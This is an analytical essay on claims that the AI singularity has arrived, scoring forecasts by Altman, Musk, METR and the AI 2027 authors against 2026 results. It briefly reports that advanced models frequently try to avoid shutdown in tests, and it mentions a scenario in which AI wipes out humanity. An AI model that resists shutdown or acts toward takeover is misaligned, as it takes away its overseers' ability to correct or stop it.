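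The essay describes a mechanism made of several feedback loops. AI tools help researchers find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and concedes that it is different from an AI rewriting its own code without help. Revenue from AI also pays for more data centres. Later, he expects people to build the first million humanoid robots in the old-fashioned way, and those robots to run mines, trucks and factories to make more robots and chips. He does not estimate how strong any of these loops is, so readers cannot tell a gentle singularity from ordinary technical progress.

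It does give dates, though it hedges most of them.

| Date | Altman's prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | "Will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights | Correct |
| 2027 | "May" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world | Not yet due |
| 2030 | One person can get much more done than in 2020, a striking change | Not yet due, though already true of many programmers |
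| 2030s | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | Not yet due |
| 2035 | Discoveries that are hard to imagine today | Not yet due, and hard to test |

Altman deserves credit for his 2026 prediction, which AI systems have far exceeded. His 2027 prediction, about robots doing tasks in the real world, needs a stricter reading before it can be scored, because robots have welded cars for decades and robot vacuums already clean floors. He presumably meant robots that can do many different jobs.

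Altman writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, such as loving one's family and swimming in lakes, but that they probably will be in other very important ways. The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory. The two predictions don't strictly contradict each other, because they are about different parts of life, but it is hard to imagine a 2035 that would prove both wrong.

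### A proof that nobody understands yet

Mathematics now provides the best evidence for what Altman and Musk said. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Many other results in mathematics assume that the hypothesis is true.

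Three months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, describes how a staff member told the model to make a serious attempt, which did improve a long-standing estimate of the minimum number of zeros on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reasonably said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

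The finished proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No person could check that much by reading it. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
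2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same output file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement, and found that they were the same.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, went through the exported proof and accepted it.

The first and third checks are important because a computer will happily confirm a flawless proof of the wrong theorem.

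On 6 October OpenAI had already announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). OpenAI also settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine reported that the company found that part of a fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast, which mathematicians also call a singularity.

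It is still unclear how original the Riemann proof is. Claude also wrote an explanation in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to release it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof, which had combined many familiar ideas. His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell whether Claude had built new theory or made unusually good use of existing techniques.

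Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### The older definitions

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil each set conditions stricter than anything in Altman's essay. The table gives a judgment on each as of December 2026.

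| Author | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | Unmet |
| Good | Machines design better machines | Partly met |
| Good | The improvements grow into an explosion | Unmet, as far as anyone can measure |
| Vinge | Minds greater than ours drive progress | Partly met, mainly in mathematics |
| Vinge | People have to discard their models of the future | Partly met, in a few fields |
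| Kurzweil | AI can do everything a person can (by 2029) | Unmet and not yet due |
| Kurzweil | Change transforms human life irreversibly | Unmet |
| Kurzweil | People merge with their machines (by 2045) | Unmet and not yet due |

Current AI doesn't meet Good's first condition, which requires a machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed everyone at AI research would be running Anthropic's research, but Claude has led only about a quarter of that work since August. Models are also weaker at some tasks than others. Live Science reported that in late July 2026 the best model scored 30.2 percent on the latest version of ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills from visual puzzles on which people score close to 100 percent. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

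The condition that machines design better machines is at most partly met, because people still choose the goals and judge the results. The intelligence explosion is harder to assess, since a single doubling of Anthropic's pace is too little evidence.

Vinge wrote that the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Keating had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and number theorists can no longer say with much confidence which problems will still be open in a year. Something like the breakdown of prediction Vinge described has happened in their field. But Vinge meant human affairs in general, and most other people can still plan a budget or a school year.

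Kurzweil's definition is the furthest from being met. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI, though he put the figure at a millionfold in his 2024 book. Nobody has yet merged with AI in the sense he means.

### What the word meant in July

Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined "singularity" and nobody but him had asked them to. Musk had in fact called it a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence, but that description is vague and fits badly with what Musk said at Davos.

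News reports of Altman's podcast remark support Marcus's point, because journalists had to supply their own definitions and chose different ones. ABC's Max Zahn, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. The Jerusalem Post took him to mean that AI produces better results than people can. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined the singularity as the point when people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, and Al Jazeera defined it as the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes increasingly hard to control. Altman was right about parts of mathematics on the Jerusalem Post's reading, but wrong, or at least early, on Al Jazeera's.

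Yaniv Romano, an electrical engineer at the Technion in Israel, thought the singularity, in the Jerusalem Post's sense, might have been reached because AI had become better than humans at solving problems. As an example, he said ChatGPT had solved a mathematical problem that only a highly trained specialist could have attempted. Results since September support his view much more strongly than the example he gave in July.

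Romano worried most about what he called the burden of verification. Models can produce thousands of results faster than people can check them, and Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) put the delay at months or years. The Riemann proof weakens this worry for mathematics written in a form that a computer can check, since volunteers verified 17 million lines in a day, but not for a proposed drug or an economic policy. The 250,000 unread pages make it easier to understand why Romano also fears that, if students let AI do their thinking, eventually nobody will be able to judge its answers.

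### Other objections, and how they have held up

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, does not think ordinary life would necessarily look different after the crucial moment. He told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week reported, that someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing. By this analogy, people can't rule out the singularity just because they still have to go to work. But the analogy doesn't support Altman and Musk's claim either, because they couldn't have noticed the crossing themselves. In January 2025, Altman said much the same about noticing takeoff.

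Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought AI still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He compared working with it to having a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, conclude from the same limitation that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. In the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they explain that training fixes a model's weights, its internal numbers, and that using the model does not change them. To make it smarter, people have to start another training run with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

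That is right about a single model, but Good's loop only requires each machine to help design the next. A company can therefore have the loop even if none of its models changes after training, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic already does. The lack of continual learning matters more for Good's first condition. People get better at a job over months of doing it, and a model that can't will probably remain worse than people at some kinds of work.

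Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass". They write that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, because AI far exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. When a system talks like a person, people imagine a mind behind the words that is catching up with theirs. Riemer and Peter call this "anthropomorphic seduction".

This is a good objection to headlines about AI becoming smarter than humans, which treat intelligence as one quantity, but it does not rule out runaway progress. Runaway progress depends on how good AI is at AI research, and a system could excel at that while failing at tasks a five-year-old finds easy.

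Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". He told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and programmers have done so since the first compilers. He is right that such a loop proves nothing by itself, since compilers helped people write better compilers for decades without an intelligence explosion. He also said that the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI was "slowly arriving", though "slowly" no longer seems accurate after METR's findings.

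Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". The two ideas are separate, since none of the three older definitions of the singularity requires a machine to be conscious. People can at least measure how fast AI improves.

Several critics judge the claim by whether people still control AI. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Marcus wrote that people can still shut AI off if they want to, and that greed is the main reason they don't. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that the most advanced models frequently try to avoid being shut down in tests, although they probably still can't get around a real kill switch. But he also said "We aren't there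 yet," defining the singularity as the point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms civilization in ways people cannot control or predict.

Marcus had made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks that an AI as good as the best people should be able to do. In the summer, he counted no more than two that AI systems could do. The list includes writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, writing a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely as important as such a discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics and Alpöge was involved throughout, so Marcus's count probably needs revising.

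He also argued that if the singularity had come, employers would not be hiring again after AI-related job cuts. The hiring is fair evidence against Musk's promises of abundance. It is weaker evidence about progress inside the AI companies, because even a very fast intelligence explosion there could take far longer to change daily life, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted. Other companies would first have to reorganize their work, and people would have to decide when to trust the new systems.

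Marcus and Ó hÉigeartaigh both preferred Hassabis's "foothills". It fits the evidence better than "in the singularity", partly because it commits him to so little. The singularity could still be a long way off, and Hassabis did not say how far.

### Who gains from saying it

Musk's podcast appearance coincided with the end of a $20 billion funding round for xAI, his AI company. Electrek, which covers electric cars, connected his claims to Tesla, whose sales had fallen for a second year. Musk had predicted AGI by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when it did not come.

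Altman's company needs enormous sums for chips and data centres. According to a second article in Fortune (2025), predictions of human-level AI help justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and many researchers regarded them as marketing spin. Even a sympathetic reader warned in the newsletter *Faster, Please!* that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer" and that his essay was meant to persuade as well as inform.

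The word "gentle" may help OpenAI as much as "singularity" does. Investors like to hear that a huge change has begun, but the same news could lead governments to impose limits. Two days before Altman's podcast, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require AI developers to build in a way to shut down their most advanced models. On the podcast, he called rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and predicted that AI would be "awesome for the world". Mowshowitz, reviewing Altman's essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was clearly the opposite.

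Some people have committed their careers or money to the idea. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is leaving to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine learning research, and investors have given Recursive Superintelligence hundreds of millions of dollars to develop self-improving AI. That suggests they are sincere, but people have also lost a great deal of money on technology they sincerely believed in. The critics have stakes too. Marcus has a bet and a long public record as a sceptic to defend. Huang's interests are harder to judge, because his company sells AI chips and would seem to gain from the excitement he dismissed.

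Someone's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found his proof on 15 November, just before the company's stock-market debut, and asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. The proof solves the most famous problem in mathematics, and the timing was very convenient for Anthropic. But the proof is correct, and anyone with a big enough computer can run the checkers instead of trusting Anthropic.

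Outsiders cannot check Altman's and Musk's claims in that way because OpenAI and xAI keep most of the relevant data private. Both companies could invite the kind of scrutiny that METR gave Anthropic and publish the findings.

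## How dated AI forecasts have scored since 2025

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 the best chess programs still lost to grandmasters, and no machine could do a receptionist's job.

Many other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and like earlier ones that had already failed, which was a good reason to ignore anyone who predicted human-level AI in about twenty years.

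Since 2025 forecasters have also made many predictions about test scores, sales and other quantities that anyone can look up within a year or two. Most of these predictions were wrong in the opposite direction.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier expectations in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He looked at the expectations of AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He also scored his own forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to several of these groups.

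| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours long (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
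| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of problems from programming competitions. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was even further off. The revenue figures are annualized, meaning recent sales are scaled up to a full year.

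Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests adjusting the leaders' forecasts, because what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. That error is small compared with a forecast of 2054 for something that happened in 2026, but a business that hired or fired people based on the leaders' forecasts could have acted a year too early.

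Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions unlike those about AI progress. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. They usually expect things to continue roughly as before, which works well for elections and wars but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months, and worse if the doubling has just sped up.

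Todd blames his errors partly on such a change. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The gap between such trends grows quickly. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, something that doubles every seven months grows eightfold, and something that doubles every four months grows 38-fold. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time halfway between them, five and a half months, expects 14-fold growth, which is less than half the true figure if the fast trend continues. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

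Todd graded the forecasts in October, although they were for the end of December, and this biased his scoring toward finding forecasts that were too low. The real figure can pass a low forecast at any time, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still turn out to be much too high. The bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, where the score was already almost three times his forecast, but it may exaggerate how one-sided the errors were. The errors also aren't independent, because several rows of the table reflect models improving at mathematics and code much faster than expected.

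Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while." People who expect little change can be right for years and then miss a large change when it comes, so their success so far is weak evidence about 2030. Forecasters also often expect people to change their habits too soon, as Kurzweil did when he expected them to give up keyboards by 2019. Revenue is an intermediate case between technical progress and social change, because it requires customers to change what they buy but not how they organize their whole company.

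### How METR measures a time horizon

The row about tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time refers to METR's time horizon, which has become the main evidence for forecasts of automated research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which is equivalent to

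p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the odds of success. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, h. Claude Mythos Preview fits this pattern, with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours. If the same curve held at higher reliability, its 99 percent horizon would be 16 hours divided by 99, or just under ten minutes. METR has not measured this, because doing so would require many more very short tasks.

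The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on its own, and agents usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

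### Extending the line

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but it has since grown faster. The best models had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024, about 90 minutes a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon therefore doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and about every four months in the second.

A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in 15 months, around the middle of 2027. At one every seven months, it would take 27 months, until the middle of 2028.

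The starting point is as uncertain as the speed. The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, and Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows the number of months from early 2026 until AI could complete month-long tasks.

| True horizon in early 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
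|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 20 | 35 |
| 12 hours | 15 | 27 |
| 66 hours | 5 | 9 |

Extrapolations of this kind have already passed one test, in which the four-month trend was more accurate than the seven-month trend. A 40-hour working week is 1.7 doublings from 12 hours, so the four-month trend would have reached it in about September or October 2026 and the seven-month trend only in early 2027. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

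METR compared several curves with the data from 2019 to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than hyperbolic growth. The doubling time has since shortened, as it would in hyperbolic growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. These four estimates are too few to show whether growth is hyperbolic. The doubling time would also have shortened if progress had switched once from a slow exponential to a faster one when companies began training reasoning models. METR also changed its tasks during this period, which makes the estimates harder to compare.

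### The ruler is too short

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. It warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 earlier tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For Mythos Preview, the margin of error ran from 8.5 hours to 55. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, the test can show that it is better than the previous model but not by how much.

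The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because it is expensive to pay a professional to work on a task for several days. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November update are estimates too. Small choices in the analysis have also begun to matter. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less.

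An error of 20 percent shifts a forecast by only about a month at the current pace, and even a twofold error shifts it by one doubling time. So these problems make it hard to rank two new models but do not undermine the trend much. A more serious problem is that the tasks leave out features of real work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, nobody has to cooperate with anyone else, and a mistake seldom ruins the whole job.

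For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks that require judgment to extrapolate a trend from them.

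### The same agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses figures from the company's own research staff to estimate how often agents finish real research tasks on their own, which allows a comparison with the test. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

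On real research, agents have about an even chance of completing a task of two or three hours, while on METR's test the best agents have the same chance at a task of a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap at 80 percent reliability. He calculated that agents could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with that reliability, after adjusting OpenAI's data for impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR had expected a gap, though a smaller one, because its professionals are new to each task and someone who knows the project may work up to ten times faster.

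Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the forecasts assume, but that depends on the success rate used. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages, with the two groups of tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50 percent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's test. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

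This calculation is rough because it uses only four percentages, and researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, it explains how enthusiasts and sceptics can form opposite impressions of the same company. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a researcher can check each result in a minute, discard failures and try again, but an agent needs to be right far more often if checking takes as long as doing the work.

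### AI 2027

The most detailed dated forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who, according to a post by the two, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, which leads to an intelligence explosion. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

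The scenario is full of numbers, so people can score it.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

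SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI fixes bugs in real software, was one of the few measures on which most forecasters were too optimistic. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a top score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81 percent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February that progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. They had also predicted that computer-using agents would impress people in demonstrations but fail at ordinary errands, which describes mid-2025 well. Time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as their model had implied, but only two thirds as fast as the curve on their chart, which they had drawn incorrectly.

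For early 2026, the scenario has AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 50 percent at its leading company. The actual speedup was probably smaller then, since Anthropic said in the spring that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress. By autumn, the actual speedup was ahead of the scenario's. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later.

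### Dates that moved out and back

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the *AI 2027* scenario, but 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year. The median and mode can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it happens by the end of 2027 is only 30 percent, and the median is 2029.

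Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their dates several times, using two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
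| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is about late 2029 |
| April 2026 | He moves it to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives the superhuman researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The change in December 2025 came from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Newspapers took this as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, reported that the expert behind a grim forecast had changed his mind. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026) reported the model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's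 own dates were earlier.

Within four months, Kokotajlo was moving his forecast earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons. New models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, so he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also assumed that an automated coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year based on his impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. The second change removes a little over one and a half doublings, or about six months, from his forecast.

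Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a software team, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore began to extrapolate other quantities too, such as revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers.

METR's November report on Anthropic then surprised the forecasters. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by that date. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

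Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman researcher would arrive, and most gave a date in 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the end of 2027, as does extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched METR's speedup, the median was February 2027.

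This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods start from data about one company, and METR's estimate of that company's pace has a wide margin of error. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They could be right about 2027, but the forecast moved more than a year later and then back again within twelve months, so it is not yet precise enough to identify a particular year.

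### Where the sceptics went wrong

Sceptics have been wrong too. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted great advances by AI in mathematics in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved the famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations and hundreds of other problems. Enthusiasts also failed to foresee this. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

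A second forecast was a closer call. In May 2025 people on social media claimed that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks of more than an hour. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis treated this as absurd in *The latest AI scaling graph*. By the deadline, AI could complete tidy tasks from METR that were many times longer than an hour. But agents were failing at most of OpenAI's messy tasks of two to four hours in March 2026, and still failed at slightly more than half in October. The enthusiasts were too early, but by months rather than decades, so the sceptics had better grounds for doubting the claim than for ridiculing it.

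A year later, after Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's chart, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. OpenAI's figures have since supported his point about reliability. He also suggested that the methods behind the gains would work best in areas like coding. That is less reassuring than he made it sound, because coding is a large part of AI research.

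Some people who take fast progress seriously have also underestimated its pace. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible. The actual horizon was about two hours, and he reasonably concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. His forecast for 2026 then proved too low, as described earlier.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys of experts give later dates for human-level AI than the AI Futures Project does, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. The 2047 estimate mentioned earlier, from the late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, is for when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The same survey's middle estimate for when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply was 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year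 gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the phrasing and had no settled date in mind.

The forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem came from a newer, December 2024 survey in the same series of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their forecast was almost three decades too late on a question about their own field, which is a reason to doubt their dates for human-level AI as well. The error does not show that human-level AI is equally close, because computers can check proofs but not most of what people do at work.

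A study by AIMultiple, a technology research firm, pools more than 8,000 predictions from earlier expert surveys, the prediction website Metaculus and statements by entrepreneurs. News articles often cite it, sometimes as if it were a poll of 8,000 scientists. The surveys are years apart and define human-level AI differently, so the large total doesn't make the estimate more precise. The total also includes the 2,778 researchers, so anyone who cites both studies counts their answers twice.

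Metaculus defines its terms more strictly than the surveys do. Its best-known question on general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to catch it out, answer hard exam and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A system could transform research and still fail because it lacked the dexterity to build the car. The AI Futures Project's milestone is a better fit for an automated researcher, though outsiders would struggle to tell when a company had reached it.

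AI systems now make such forecasts themselves. In September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. All the Cup's questions were due to resolve by September, so winning it is weak evidence of how well the same systems would date a breakthrough several years away.

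## Earlier predictions that programmers or code would disappear, 1954 to 2025

People have predicted the end of programming since the first compilers, long before the recent forecasts about AI. Several of the tools that prompted these predictions worked about as well as their makers promised. They removed the most mechanical part of the job, and people then wrote more programs.

### Hopper's tape and the promise of FORTRAN

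In the early 1950s programmers wrote the processor's numeric instructions themselves and copied useful routines from one program into the next by hand. Grace Hopper, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, wrote a program called A-0 to do the copying. A student history project on the NHD site describes how she gave it a list of call numbers and it found the matching routines on magnetic tape. A-0 cut a month of coding to five minutes, according to *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error* (engrlog, 2026), a critique of Musk's forecast about binaries. But Hopper recalled that nobody would use it, because people told her computers could only do arithmetic.

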